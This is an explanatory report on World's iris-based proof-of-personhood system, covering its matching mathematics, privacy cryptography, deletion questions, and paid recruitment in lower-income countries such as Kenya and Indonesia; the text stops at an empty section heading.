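# Iris and Face Enrolment in Lower-Income Countries and the Control of Human Verification Online

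## Why proof of being human is in demand, and who is being enrolled

Proof of personhood is evidence that an online account belongs to a real person who has no other account of that kind. Websites, banks and employers have begun to ask for it because AI systems can now open accounts, write messages and imitate a face on a video call well enough to pass for people. The best-known supplier is World, a project called Worldcoin until October 2024. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, photographs people's faces and irises with a device called the Orb and issues a credential, World ID, to anyone not already enrolled.

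Much of the enrolment has taken place in the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. World gave people there cryptocurrency for standing in front of an Orb. Governments in some of the same countries have built far larger registers of faces, fingerprints and irises for national ID programmes. The companies now signing up to use World's proof are mostly American, so they are largely in different places from the people who supplied the biometrics.

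### One person, many accounts

Most online services treat each account as a person. A poll counts one vote per account and a ticket shop might sell four seats per account, so somebody with 1,000 accounts can cast 1,000 votes and buy 4,000 seats. Computer scientists call using many accounts this way a Sybil attack. The name comes from a 1973 book about a psychiatric patient with multiple personalities, and John Douceur introduced it to computer science in a 2002 paper.

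If an extra account costs *c* to open and brings in *b*, the attacker gains *b* − *c* on each one and will keep opening accounts as long as *b* is larger. Most defences raise *c*. A CAPTCHA, a sign-up puzzle in which the visitor reads warped letters or picks out traffic lights, adds a few seconds of work per account. It doesn't limit the number of accounts, so one patient person could always solve a hundred puzzles and open a hundred accounts. Proof of personhood attempts to set that limit. If it works, a cheat who already holds one credential can get another only by borrowing or buying someone else's.

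*How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) reports that during the presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, Ticketmaster's systems received 3.5 billion requests in one day, and tickets were on resale minutes later for as much as 70 times face value. Tools for Humanity now offers artists Concert Kit, which reserves seats for verified people. The musician Anderson .Paak used it to set aside 1,000 tickets and reportedly blocked more than 100,000 bot attempts. He endorsed the product at a company event, so the figure is more of a promotional claim than a measurement, and it counts attempts rather than individual scalpers.

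### Why the old signs of a person have stopped working

AI systems can solve CAPTCHAs, so the puzzles do little to stop software but still inconvenience people, seriously so for those with poor eyesight. Writing style also does little to distinguish people from software now. Maintaining a believable voice for each account used to be the hard part of running a hundred of them, but a language model can do it at almost no cost. Birchall reports that Jen Wong, chief operating officer of Reddit, a site made up almost entirely of strangers' writing, suggested that some form of "proof of human" check may become inevitable.

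A live video call stayed reliable for longer than other everyday evidence, but it now proves little because fraudsters can appear on screen with a generated face and voice. Chief executives have become a common target. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that Zoom planned to use World ID against such impersonation, and that DocuSign was testing it to check that a person, not a bot or a hijacked account, was behind a signature. The Zoom feature had arrived by October. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes a small blue badge beside callers who have passed World's checks, and names Bain Capital and VanEck among the financial firms adopting the technology.

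Many AI agents, systems that carry out online tasks by themselves on someone's behalf, are legitimate visitors to websites. A person who sends an agent to buy a train ticket, for example, is a customer. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports World's argument, made in October 2026, that websites may block any agent that cannot show there is a person behind its request, and so lose a sale. Amazon had blocked an agent called Muse shortly after its launch. World also noted that agents can multiply while the human population stays finite. A shop that wants to ration something therefore has to count people, because it can't work out how many customers it has from the number of visitors.

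There is real evidence of demand for proof of being human, but much of it comes from interested parties. Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, told Birchall that bots now "sound, look, and behave almost indistinguishably from humans online". That is about right, but he has a commercial interest in saying it. Birchall puts bots at more than half of all internet traffic without giving a source, and the figure would be a poor measure of fraud anyway, since harmless programs such as search-engine crawlers are bots too. Birchall also cites a more specific forecast from Juniper Research, which put losses to digital advertising fraud at $56 billion in 2025 and more than $131 billion by 2030. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that several customers were still running tests in April, and that Bain Capital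 both uses the product and invests in Tools for Humanity. Sam Altman chairs Tools for Humanity and also runs OpenAI, one of the companies whose models created the problem.

### Four different questions

Suppose a woman in Buenos Aires opens an account with an online bank. The bank identifies her, or establishes who she is, by reading the name and number on her national ID card. When someone later logs in, the bank uses authentication to check that this is the same person who opened the account. A password or a passkey (a cryptographic key that her phone stores and unlocks) is enough for that, and would work even if the bank had never learned her name.

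A liveness check tests whether a living person is now in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a mask or a generated video, which is why banking apps have people turn their heads. A uniqueness check tests whether that person has enrolled before, perhaps under another name or on another phone. Uniqueness is the check that matters against a Sybil attack, because someone who has already enrolled can still pass the other three. Birchall notes that a passkey can show control of a device but doesn't rule out one person or machine operating thousands of accounts.

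Checking uniqueness also requires more comparisons than authentication does. To authenticate the woman, the bank compares her with her own stored record. To establish that she is new, an issuer (the body that checks a person and grants the credential) has to compare her with everybody it has already enrolled, a step known as deduplication. The issuer therefore has to keep comparable data about each of those people. World uses a string of bits computed from the iris. Because this check cannot detect a second enrolment in another system, every issuer has a reason to enrol very large numbers of people.

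World's products now partly separate the questions. According to EconoTimes, World's app offers a Proof of Human, which shows uniqueness and requires a visit to an Orb; a Proof of Presence, which uses a quick phone check; and a Proof of Attributes, which confirms a detail such as age or nationality from a government document without revealing the holder's identity. In April, Axios described three levels of check, by selfie, government ID or Orb, and each company using the system chooses its level. A website that "uses World ID" therefore does not necessarily admit each person only once.

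Proof that a caller is human is easily confused with proof that they are who they claim to be. According to Nusca, the Zoom badge signals both. The check behind the badge uses a phone camera to compare the caller with the record made at the Orb, which establishes that the same person once stood in front of an Orb. It doesn't supply a name, which has to come from somewhere else, such as an employer who knows which employee holds which credential.

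There are ways to count each person only once without biometrics. In 2017, a group of researchers proposed the term "proof of personhood" for a scheme in which participants gather at set places at the same time, so that each person can collect only one token. Other schemes have people vouch for one another. The gatherings are hard to organise and easy to miss, and members of a vouching network can secretly vouch for people who don't exist. Neither approach has come near the scale of World or of a national ID programme. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice among such systems as a balance between privacy, free speech and authenticity.

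### Paying people to enrol, or requiring it

Private enrolment drives have to persuade people who mostly have no immediate use for the credential. World did this by paying people in a cryptocurrency called WLD to let the Orb scan their irises, as Weiss (2025) reported when the project opened in the United States.

Governments do not need to pay people to enrol, because people need the resulting ID to get services. India's Aadhaar programme is the largest government drive, with more than a billion people on its register. A state that already holds a deduplicated register could in principle issue its own proof of personhood. For many people in the Global South, the state would be the second body to hold their irises or face.

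World began with trials run by Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern founded in 2019. By March 2022 the trials had verified 450,000 people in 24 countries, and the company used their data to train its algorithms. World had enrolled about two million people by May 2023 and launched formally that July. It had a few Orb sites in the United States from the start, but did not offer its token there until its full US launch in May 2025. A nonprofit, the World Foundation, is now formally in charge of the protocol, the shared technical rules on which World ID runs.

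Reports of the project's size use two counts, one of everyone with the app and one of people verified by an Orb. Only the verified count bears on uniqueness. In late April 2025 the project announced 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that an Orb had checked only 12.35 million of the holders. The other 13.75 million had the app and an unverified ID. By September 2025 there were about 33 million app users and 15 million verified people, and in January 2026 Biometric Update gave nearly 40 million and over 17 million. The verified count was about 17.9 million in April 2026 and more than 18 million in July, when PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* also relayed a total of 475 million proofs used, or about 26 for each verified person.

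World's growth has nearly stopped compared with the year before. Eightco (2025), a listed company that holds WLD and so has an interest in reporting growth, announced 16.9 million verified people at the end of September 2025, 1.9 million more than three weeks earlier. World added little more than a million in the next ten months. In 2021 it had predicted a billion users by 2023. Regulators in the Philippines and Thailand ordered World to stop scanning in October and November 2025, which must account for part of the slowdown, but probably not all of it.

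Figures for single countries are less complete, and some are old. CoinGape's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin Records 500,000 World ID Verifications In Argentina* repeated the project's own claims for four countries around January 2024, three of them as shares of the population. BeInCrypto's *World Builds Proof of Human for the Internet’s Future of Trust* gives round numbers for two Asian countries from 2025, when World had more than 1,500 Orbs in 23 countries.

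| Country | People verified | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1.2 million | November 2025 | Thai regulator's order |
| United States | 824,100 | April 2025 | Protos |
| Argentina | 500,000 (over 1% of the population) | January 2024 | CoinGape |
| Spain | 0.8% of the population, roughly 390,000 | January 2024 | CoinGape |
| Chile | 1.5% of the population, roughly 290,000 | January 2024 | CoinGape |
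| Portugal | 2.5% of the population, roughly 260,000 | January 2024 | CoinGape |
| Japan | over 100,000 | 2025 | BeInCrypto |
| Singapore | over 100,000 | 2025 | BeInCrypto |

The American figure predates the launch there, which World explained to Protos by saying that Orbs had earlier been on a "tour" of the country. A year later the Wall Street Journal, cited by Axios, put the total for all of North America at roughly 1.1 million, about one in sixteen of the people verified worldwide. Thailand alone had more, with 1.2 million. The Thai regulator ordered World to delete their data, but the worldwide total did not fall afterwards, which suggests that it counts everyone the Orbs have ever verified, regardless of what later happened to their records.

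In June 2026, after layoffs, Tools for Humanity said it would shrink its presence in most markets and concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as Biometric Update reported. World ID will stay free for holders, and applications that request proof of being human will pay fees. The new plan drops earlier talk of a worldwide basic income paid in the project's token, which had been a large part of what World offered poorer countries.

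### The law that applies at the Orb

Data protection laws give people rights over information about them and place duties on whoever collects it. A public body called a data protection authority enforces the law. It takes complaints, demands documents and can usually order a company to stop collecting data or to delete what it has. Many authorities can also impose fines. Some visit a company's premises, as Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did in January 2024 when it executed warrants at six World sites.

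A company needs a legal ground for handling personal data, and for biometrics that is commonly the person's consent. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and many national laws with similar rules, consent is valid only if people give it freely, for a stated purpose, through a clear act and after learning what will happen to their data. They must also be able to withdraw it later. Each condition is harder to meet at an Orb than on a web form. Offering a payment or reward makes it doubtful that consent is freely given, especially where the payment is large relative to a day's wage. Withdrawal is difficult because a system that deletes all of a person's data can no longer detect whether that person enrols again. Government programmes mostly avoid these problems because they rely on legislation instead of consent.

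Some laws also require a data protection impact assessment before risky processing begins. This is a written study describing what the organisation will collect and why it needs it, what could go wrong for the people concerned, and what it will do about those risks. The timing matters more with irises than with most data, because people can't replace their irises after a leak as they could a password. In Kenya, the High Court treated the lack of an adequate assessment as one reason to order the deletion of the data World had collected there.

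## How an iris scan becomes a reusable proof of being one person

A person visits an Orb once and then uses the resulting credential from a phone, possibly for years. World has to turn pictures of the person's two eyes into data that a computer can compare with data from millions of earlier visitors. It also has to prevent that comparison from being linked to what the person later does online.

### What the Orb records

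The Orb photographs the visitor's face and takes high-resolution pictures of both irises in near-infrared light. It also tests whether the eyes belong to a living person. Biometric Update's *World ID* describes cameras that take pictures from several angles and in several bands of light, partly to catch spoofs. A spoof could be a printed eye or a patterned contact lens.

Software on the Orb then converts each picture into an iris code, following steps described in WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's whitepaper. A neural network labels every pixel as pupil, iris, white of the eye or eyelash, and the software rejects pictures that are blurred or show too little iris. Next it unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels out differences in distance and pupil size. Small wave-shaped filters then pass over the rectangle and produce two bits at each point of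 a grid, which roughly record whether there is a line or an edge there. A second string of bits, the mask, marks the positions that eyelids or lashes obscured.

At this point the Orb holds the image of the face, the infrared pictures and two complete codes. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that the Orb then encrypts the data, sends it to the visitor's phone and permanently deletes its own copy. The Orb also splits the codes into pieces and sends them to servers for matching. A secure chip signs them so that the servers can tell they came from a genuine device. A visitor can't check the deletion by looking at the Orb, so she has to trust the hardware and whoever inspected it.

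### Comparing two codes

Two pictures of the same eye never give identical codes, so the software measures how far apart they are. The fractional Hamming distance is the share of bits that differ, counting only the positions that both pictures show clearly:

distance = (positions visible in both codes where the bits differ) ÷ (positions visible in both codes)

*Quick Primer*, a short explainer on a Cambridge University site, compares the codes 11000100 and 01101110. They differ in four of eight places, a distance of 0.5, which is the average for two unrelated strings of random bits. People tilt their heads, and an eye can roll in its socket by almost 15 degrees either way, so the software also shifts one code along the other and compares them again. Moved one place to the left, the second code becomes 11011100 and the distance drops to 2/8, or 0.25. If an eyelash covered the fourth position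 in either picture, the mask would remove that position from the count, leaving one difference in seven places, or 0.14.

World's codes are much longer. *Large-Scale MPC*, in which Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) designed the matching system that World adopted, gives 12,800 bits per eye and 31 rotations per comparison. Over that many bits, chance differences even out. According to WorldDAO, the distance between two different eyes averages about 0.45 after the software has picked the rotation that gives the closest match, while two pictures of one eye taken weeks apart are typically near 0.2. The system declares a match whenever the distance falls below a threshold set between these values. According to World's whitepaper, the chance of two different eyes falling below 0.38 is 1.6 in ten million.

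Neighbouring bits in an iris code tend to agree, so the code holds less information than its length suggests. Daugman, who invented the standard 2,048-bit code, calculated in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that it carries about as much randomness as 245 tosses of a fair coin. That is still plenty, since fewer than one in a billion runs of 245 tosses are under 30% heads.

### Tiny error rates, multiplied by millions

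A false match happens when the software mistakes a new applicant for someone already enrolled and refuses an honest person as a duplicate. A false non-match happens when the software fails to recognise someone already enrolled, which gives a cheat a second credential.

Suppose each comparison has probability *p* of a false match and *N* people are already enrolled. A newcomer falsely matches none of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and is wrongly refused with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance of a wrongful refusal is about 1.5% with 15 million people enrolled and 63% with a billion. The total number of wrongful refusals is roughly *pN*²/2 while *pN* is small, so a system with that error rate would have turned away about 112,000 honest people by the time it reached 15 million enrolments.

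The solution is a stricter threshold, which works very well for irises. The table compares Daugman's predicted false match rates for a single eye with the rates that the US standards institute NIST later measured, in tests of up to 1.2 trillion comparisons. A person who had enrolled twice would have looked like a false match, so for the largest test NIST compared two groups of people from places so far apart that nobody could be in both. The last two columns apply the formula above to the predicted rates.

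| Threshold | Predicted false match rate | Measured rate | Newcomer wrongly refused, 18 million enrolled | Newcomer wrongly refused, one billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 24 million | 59% | nearly 100% |
| 0.31 | 1 in 137 million | 1 in 165 million | 12% | 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 1.6% | 60% |
| 0.29 | 1 in 9 billion | not measured | 0.2% | 11% |
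| 0.28 | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion | 0.02% | 1.1% |

Daugman reports that a stricter matching threshold can cut the false match rate by a factor of 10,000 or more while less than doubling the share of missed duplicates. His specific thresholds don't carry over to World, whose iris codes are longer and use different filters.

World has published two false match rates. At the first, 1.6 in ten million, a newcomer today would have a 94% chance of being wrongly refused. World clearly isn't refusing that many people, so it must be using a stricter test. The second rate, 1 in 40 trillion, is almost exactly the square of the first, so it seems to apply when both eyes have to match. At that rate, a newcomer's risk of wrongful refusal is about 1 in 2 million now and would be 1 in 5,000 with eight billion people enrolled.

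Requiring both eyes to match makes cheating easier, since someone who disguises one eye looks like a new person. If the software fails to match a single eye with probability *f*, and errors on the two eyes are independent, it misses a returning cheat with probability about 2*f* under a both-eyes rule and *f*² under an either-eye rule. The whitepaper chapter concludes that the either-eye rule stops working at a few million users and that World would need the both-eyes rule for billions. But Bloemen and colleagues describe the check on both irises as extra protection against missed duplicates, which sounds like the either-eye rule. With a strict enough threshold, either rule could work for today's number of users, and the published documents don't make clear which one World uses.

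The tests behind these rates are small. World compared 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and found no errors. By a common rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true error rate as high as 3/*n*, or about 1 in 800,000 here, and pairs drawn from 303 people are far from independent. World's figure of 1 in 40 trillion is therefore extrapolated from a curve. Daugman extrapolated in a similar way for his own code, and NIST later confirmed his result, which is a decent reason to take World's seriously.

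The evidence on missed duplicates is weaker. The *IRIS Performance Card* for World's open-source software reports a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at a false match rate of one in a million, based on images of 98 people, most of them paid participants. In a much larger independent test in 2018, with 160,000 people enrolled, NIST found that the best matcher missed about 1 in 150 duplicates at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 newcomers. According to World's whitepaper, the Orb has more than ten times the resolution of ordinary iris scanners, which could explain some of the difference between the two miss rates. The miss rate doesn't grow with *N*, because only a match with the person's own earlier record can reveal a duplicate.

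Some of the standard test data includes few Africans, although World recruited heavily in Africa. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* reports that 1.53% of a large University of Notre Dame database was tagged as black or African-American, and World's performance card relies on public datasets from the same university. Daugman measured 228 bits of randomness in a West African collection, compared with his usual 245. By his figures, a drop from 245 bits to 225 makes a false match seven or eight times as likely at a threshold of 0.28. West Africans would therefore be wrongly refused more often than others at any given threshold, but lowering the threshold by 0.01 would roughly cancel the difference.

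### Matching codes that nobody holds whole

A database of complete iris codes is dangerous to keep because a thief who copied it could look for the same people in other iris databases. World's early system nevertheless kept the codes on a central server, and World used that system to scan people in Kenya before the 2024 redesign.

Bloemen and colleagues replaced the server with three computing parties, none of which can read a code alone, using a method called secret sharing. To share the secret number 1, for example, the method uses a line that starts at 1 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 5. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 6, 11 and 16, and each party gets one of them. The party with 6 learns nothing about the secret, because a line through 6 could have started at any number. Any two parties together can work out the line and recover the 1. The real arithmetic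 wraps around at 65,536, like the hours on a clock, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

Secure multi-party computation lets the three parties calculate with their shares without combining them. For iris codes, the first step is to replace each visible 0 with +1, each visible 1 with −1 and each hidden position with 0. When two codes are multiplied position by position and the products are summed, each agreement adds 1 to the total and each disagreement subtracts 1. If *m* positions are visible in both codes and *d* of them disagree, the total is *m* − 2*d*. The distance *d*/*m* is therefore below a threshold *t* exactly when the total is above (1 − 2*t*)*m*.

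Each party can do the multiplying and adding using only its own shares. The parties exchange messages only afterwards, to compare the hidden total with the threshold. They can then merge the results for the whole database into a single yes or no, which doesn't show whose code matched.

This used to be far too slow. Janus, a system for stopping people from registering twice for humanitarian aid, took 40 seconds to search 8,000 people when it worked on encrypted data. With eight high-end graphics processors per party, Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Checking a newcomer to World takes about 1.1 billion comparisons (18 million people × two eyes × 31 rotations), which would take roughly a quarter of a second at that speed.

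The privacy depends on all three parties running the software as written and on no two of them colluding, since any two could rebuild every code in the database. The designers say they could adapt the protocol to withstand a party that cheats, but they built and measured the version that assumes nobody does. The three parties therefore need to be independent of one another in practice as well as formally.

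### From a clear result to a credential

If the search finds no match, the issuer can grant the credential. The holder's phone generates a long random secret, *s*, and sends the issuer only a commitment to it, which is a scrambled version of *s* that nobody can unscramble. The holder can later prove that she knows the secret that produced it. The issuer adds the commitment to a public list, which has one entry for each person who has passed and contains no names or iris data. World ID launched on Semaphore, an open-source design that works this way.

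*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes ways to enrol more than once by exploiting the gap between the search and the list. In one, a person opens two enrolment sessions at the same time. Neither search finds her, because she isn't in the database yet, so she gets two credentials even though every component worked correctly. In another, the enrollee's own device has the system search for her real template but store an empty one, so the next search can't find her. The server could produce the same result by dropping the new record, whether by accident or on purpose.

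The BioBind protocol closes these gaps with four requirements. First, the template searched for, the template stored and the commitment on the credential must all come from one capture. Second, each update must add exactly the declared record and change nothing else. Third, a search that finds no match counts only if nobody has joined the database since, so when two sessions collide, the later one must start again. Fourth, the search result must be correct. The researchers list the first three requirements as not established by the protocol that World's designers published, but they don't claim to have found any of these gaps in World's live service.

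### Proving it to a website

Suppose a website is running a poll and wants one vote per person. The visitor's phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind some commitment on the list without revealing which one. This proof alone doesn't stop her from voting repeatedly, because she could send a thousand of them and the site couldn't tell that they all came from her.

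The nullifier deals with this. It is a number that the phone computes from the secret and a label for the place of use:

nullifier = hash(*s*, label)

A hash is a function that always turns the same input into the same output but can't be run backwards. The proof also shows that the phone used the right *s*. If the woman votes twice in the poll, the site receives the same nullifier twice and rejects the second vote. Another site uses a different label and receives a number that looks unrelated, so the two sites can't link her by comparing records. A site that uses one label for everything gives her a permanent pseudonym there and can enforce a ban. If it uses a new label for each poll, the nullifiers don't link her votes even within that site.

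The website receives the proof and the nullifier, but not her iris code or name. It may still learn her name in other ways. Most sites also have an email address, a payment card or a network address, and any of these could link her across sites. Wang and colleagues exclude identification through the network from their privacy proof. After enrolment, her privacy online depends more on *s*, the number stored on her phone, than on her iris code. Anyone who obtained *s* could compute her nullifier for every site that uses the system and then recognise her wherever the nullifiers are visible.

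### Why faces come in only afterwards

The nullifier limits each credential to one vote, but it can't show that the person holding the phone is the one who enrolled. That person could have sold the credential or passed its proofs to an AI agent. World therefore checks the user's face again when a website requires more assurance.

Faces aren't distinctive enough to use for everything, although that would be simpler. Daugman gives the example of a good face matcher that confuses two strangers once in 1,000 comparisons. In a group of 38 people, it would more likely than not confuse at least one pair. All faces share a layout and most are nearly symmetrical, which leaves less room for chance variation. About 1% of people also have an identical twin, whose face is similar but whose iris code differs as much as a stranger's.

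Wang and colleagues measured the same problem on photographs of celebrities. With 1,645 people enrolled, their face model's original setting flagged 83% of newcomers as duplicates. At settings strict enough for a million people, it would have missed more than 60% of real duplicates. They used a public model from 2018 and uncontrolled web photographs, so a commercial system should do better. It would need to be thousands of times better to match iris recognition.

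Re-authentication compares one face with one stored record, so *N* is 1 and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 stays at 1 in 1,000. That is low enough to stop most people who pick up somebody else's phone. An ordinary phone camera can take the picture, whereas World's iris codes need the Orb's infrared images.

World has a working method for this, Face Auth, which makes the comparison on the phone. It has also drafted a different method in two specifications, WIP-201 and WIP-202, which was still in beta at the end of October 2026. The draft method sends the raw face images to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a cloud server that even the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. A closed matching program inside the enclave compares the images and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof then ties that result to the person's credential and to the website's specific request, so nobody can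 reuse it elsewhere.

| | Face Auth on the phone | WIP-201/202 draft | BioBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the raw face goes | Stays on the phone | To a cloud enclave | Stays with the user |
| What makes the comparison | World's app | A closed program in the enclave | The user's phone or PC, with a proof that others can check |
| What a website has to trust | The app and the phone | The enclave, the program's supplier, and the app and phone that took the picture | A certified camera module |

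The draft probably appeals to websites, because a user can no longer fake the comparison by tampering with her phone. It is worse for the user than the earlier design, because her face data now leaves her control at each check and its protection depends on a hardware enclave. According to Bloemen and colleagues, the designers of Janus acknowledged that attackers regularly break enclaves. The program is also closed, so she can't inspect it.

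BioBind shows that a face check can avoid that trade-off. Its prototype took about 2.0 seconds to produce the proof, compared with 1.1 seconds when the researchers trusted the camera module to do the matching. Checking the proof on an Ethereum-style blockchain used about 305,000 units of gas, the unit such networks use to charge for computation. The prototype blocked every attack in its test suite, and a separate component stored 16,384 encrypted registrations in each of three runs without a decoding error.

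The protocol is still far from being a product. The tests used software in place of the camera modules and simulated the committee that confirms each enrolment. Every user would have to carry a certified camera module, which nobody yet sells for this purpose. The cryptography also can't make up for errors in biometric matching. In one complete run, the protocol worked without error, but the face matcher failed to recognise a returning person from a different photograph, so that person got a second credential. When 98 volunteers deliberately changed their appearance, 1.8% of their 3,273 attempts to enrol again succeeded. The rate rose to about 6% when they covered their eyes or hair.

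### People the Orb turns away, and people it could invent

Some people can't get a usable iris code at all. In tests on one public dataset, World's software failed to process 4 of 2,953 images, or 0.135%. That understates the problem in the field, because such datasets include only people whose eyes a scanner could already photograph. Forrester lists eye disorders and alcohol, which widens the pupil, as possible causes of failed scans. According to the performance card, the Orb's error rates are low partly because of strict quality control, which also rejects more images. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, argues that proof of personhood has to be open to nearly everyone, and counts exclusion among the failures of biometric systems already in use. A person whom the software mistakes for somebody else is even worse off than one it can't scan, because she has to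 contest a one-word answer while the system hides the record she supposedly matched.

A compromised Orb could do more damage than any of these errors. *The Orb's Eye*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that states or criminals might compromise the devices. An attacker who extracted an Orb's signing key could make up iris codes and submit them as genuine. Deduplication wouldn't catch them, because a random string of bits is about 0.5 away from every real iris code, just as a new person's code would be. Multi-party matching would process the invented code like any other, and the attacker could then generate valid zero-knowledge proofs for a person who doesn't exist. World would have to catch the fraud by other means, such as looking for Orbs that enrol people at an impossible rate.

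An Orb could also issue only valid credentials but secretly keep the pictures. BioBind has both weaknesses too, since its security argument assumes that the enrolment station computes correctly and deletes the data it captured.

Someone who loses her phone also loses the secret *s* stored on it. She can keep a backup, but anyone who steals or buys the backup then has a working credential. She can also return to an Orb, but the matching system will recognise her eyes and reject her as a duplicate unless World can first retire her old credential. To do that, World has to find out which commitment on the list is hers, and the system is designed to hide that link. A new secret would also give her new nullifiers, so every website would treat her as a new user who hadn't yet voted or claimed her share. Ford's standard is that people should be able to rebuild their digital personhood from scratch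 after losing everything, even their memory. Irises suit this standard because people always have them, but they allow recovery only if the issuer keeps a link between the eyes and the credential.

### What "deleted" can mean

Once a person has used World ID for a while, traces of their iris scan remain in several places, and deleting each one has a different effect.

| Data | Who holds it | What happens if they delete it |
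|---|---|---|
| Pictures of face and irises, complete iris codes | The user's phone, in encrypted form (the Orb is meant to erase its copy) | Face Auth has nothing to compare with, and World can't upgrade the code without a new scan |
| Shares of the iris codes | The three computing parties | The system no longer recognises the person, who could enrol again |
| Commitment | The public list | The credential stops working |
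| Nullifiers | Each website where the person used the proof | The website forgets that she has already taken part |

A company can therefore truthfully say that it has deleted a person's iris images while the system can still recognise her, because recognition uses the shares of her iris code. In World's published scheme, any two of the three parties can rebuild the code from their shares. At least two must therefore delete their shares, including any backups, to leave a single share that reveals nothing about the code.

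Operators of proof-of-personhood systems have a strong reason to keep the shares, since anyone whose data was fully deleted could enrol again as a newcomer. BioBind doesn't solve this either, because it detects colliding enrolments by counting records and relies on a database that only grows. Its designers say deletion would need a different design.

In a statement quoted by Forrester, World says that the data is "entirely self-custodial", meaning that it is stored on the user's own device and that neither World nor Tools for Humanity ever has access to the images. That can't have been true throughout the project's history, because the whitepaper chapter lists a custodial option, under which the issuer stored people's images on request so that it could recompute their codes after an upgrade. The chapter says that World would probably withdraw this option.

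Whether the claim holds for the present system depends on what a share is. World can fairly say that a single share is random noise to the party holding it, and that no party ever sees an image of an eye or an iris code. The counterargument is that two parties could reconstruct the code whenever they chose, and that even if they don't, the three use their shares jointly to recognise each person who returns to an Orb. European data protection law treats information as personal if it can single somebody out, which is the purpose of a deduplication database. The counterargument is therefore stronger, at least for the three parties taken together, and regulators have pressed World on deletion for similar reasons. A Kenyan or Brazilian who asks World to erase her data has reason to ask specifically about the shares.

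## How people are recruited and paid, and whether paid consent is valid

### Paid by the scan

World used local contractors, called Orb operators, to persuade people to look into an Orb, and paid them a commission on each sign-up. BuzzFeed News obtained contracts and internal presentations that set out the terms during the trials of 2021 and early 2022. Applicants sent in a video and a plan for a sign-up business. Accepted applicants each started with one Orb and a target of about 500 sign-ups a week. An operator who missed the target two weeks running lost the Orb, while one who passed 700 sign-ups two weeks running could get a second.

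Operators normally received $3 per sign-up in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, and $6 for each one above a weekly target of 500, so a week with 700 sign-ups brought in $2,700. The company encouraged operators to hire helpers and, according to Guo and Renaldi, who investigated the trials for MIT Technology Review, let the operators set the helpers' pay. Bryan Mtembei, a recent engineering graduate in the Kenyan city of Nakuru, got 50 shillings (44 cents) a scan and signed up between 150 and 200 people. At the normal rate, the operator above him would have collected almost seven times as much for the same scans.

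Operators set up in places where people gathered. StatNano (2022) describes an operator who offered students in a Bangalore classroom 25 tokens each for a scan. WeeTracker's *Disruption or Dystopia?* (2023) found stands in at least two Nairobi shopping malls and cited a local report of as many as 16 sites across the city. In Sudan, operators struggled to explain digital money to people who had no email address, so they ran a prize draw for AirPods and collected about 20,000 sign-ups.

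In West Java, Indonesia, the operators recruited people through local government. Guo and Renaldi describe an event at an Islamic primary school in the village of Gunungguruh, where some residents had queued since six in the morning and village officials handed out numbered tickets. The headmaster of one school that hosted a sign-up event said he couldn't refuse, because the instruction came from a more senior official. That official paid out 2,000 rupiah, about 14 cents, for each person scanned, using money from a company co-founded by World's top-performing operator in Indonesia. Many residents assumed that the government was running the event, since it had been distributing aid during the pandemic. World called the payments an isolated incident that it hadn't known about, and suggested that most of the money had probably covered genuine costs.

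In March 2022, World began paying operators in some markets $5.30 for each new user who came back to claim tokens at least three times, and $0.60 for each one who didn't. Operators needed about 51% of their recruits to come back at least three times to match the old flat commission of $3 per recruit. This gave them a reason to find people who would use the app, which the flat commission had not. Operators were furious, and some announced a strike for 1 April. World told Guo and Renaldi that it was moving away from paying by the number of sign-ups.

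### What the person in front of the Orb received

The offer to enrollees kept changing too. Fortune (2021) reported in October that a scan would earn between $10 and $200 in tokens, with early recruits getting the most. Protos' *People who donated their eyeballs to Worldcoin feel cheated* describes a promise of $20 in tokens over two years, with $2 up front. Some people could instead take $20 in bitcoin, which they could sell, until World ended that option in autumn 2021. World then offered 25 of its own tokens, which had no price because the currency didn't exist yet. From March 2022, people in some markets had to claim them in ten weekly instalments of 2.5.

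The tokens became tradable in July 2023. The Conversation valued a grant of 25 at about $50, or roughly 7,000 Kenyan shillings. The legal minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi was then about 15,200 shillings a month, so people received nearly half a month's minimum wage for a scan that took minutes. Many Kenyans work informally and earn less than the minimum wage. In the United States, $50 is about seven hours' pay at the federal minimum wage, and a grant worth the same share of a month's minimum wage would have been close to $580.

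How much people got for their tokens depended on whether they knew how to sell them. Orato's *Easy money or desperation?* (2023) profiles an Argentine who had once mined cryptocurrency and so knew how to convert his grant safely into local currency. A Kenyan woman told Quartz that she felt "heartbroken" after exchanging $120 worth of tokens, more than two grants' worth at the July price, for $20.

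### What two investigations found in 2022

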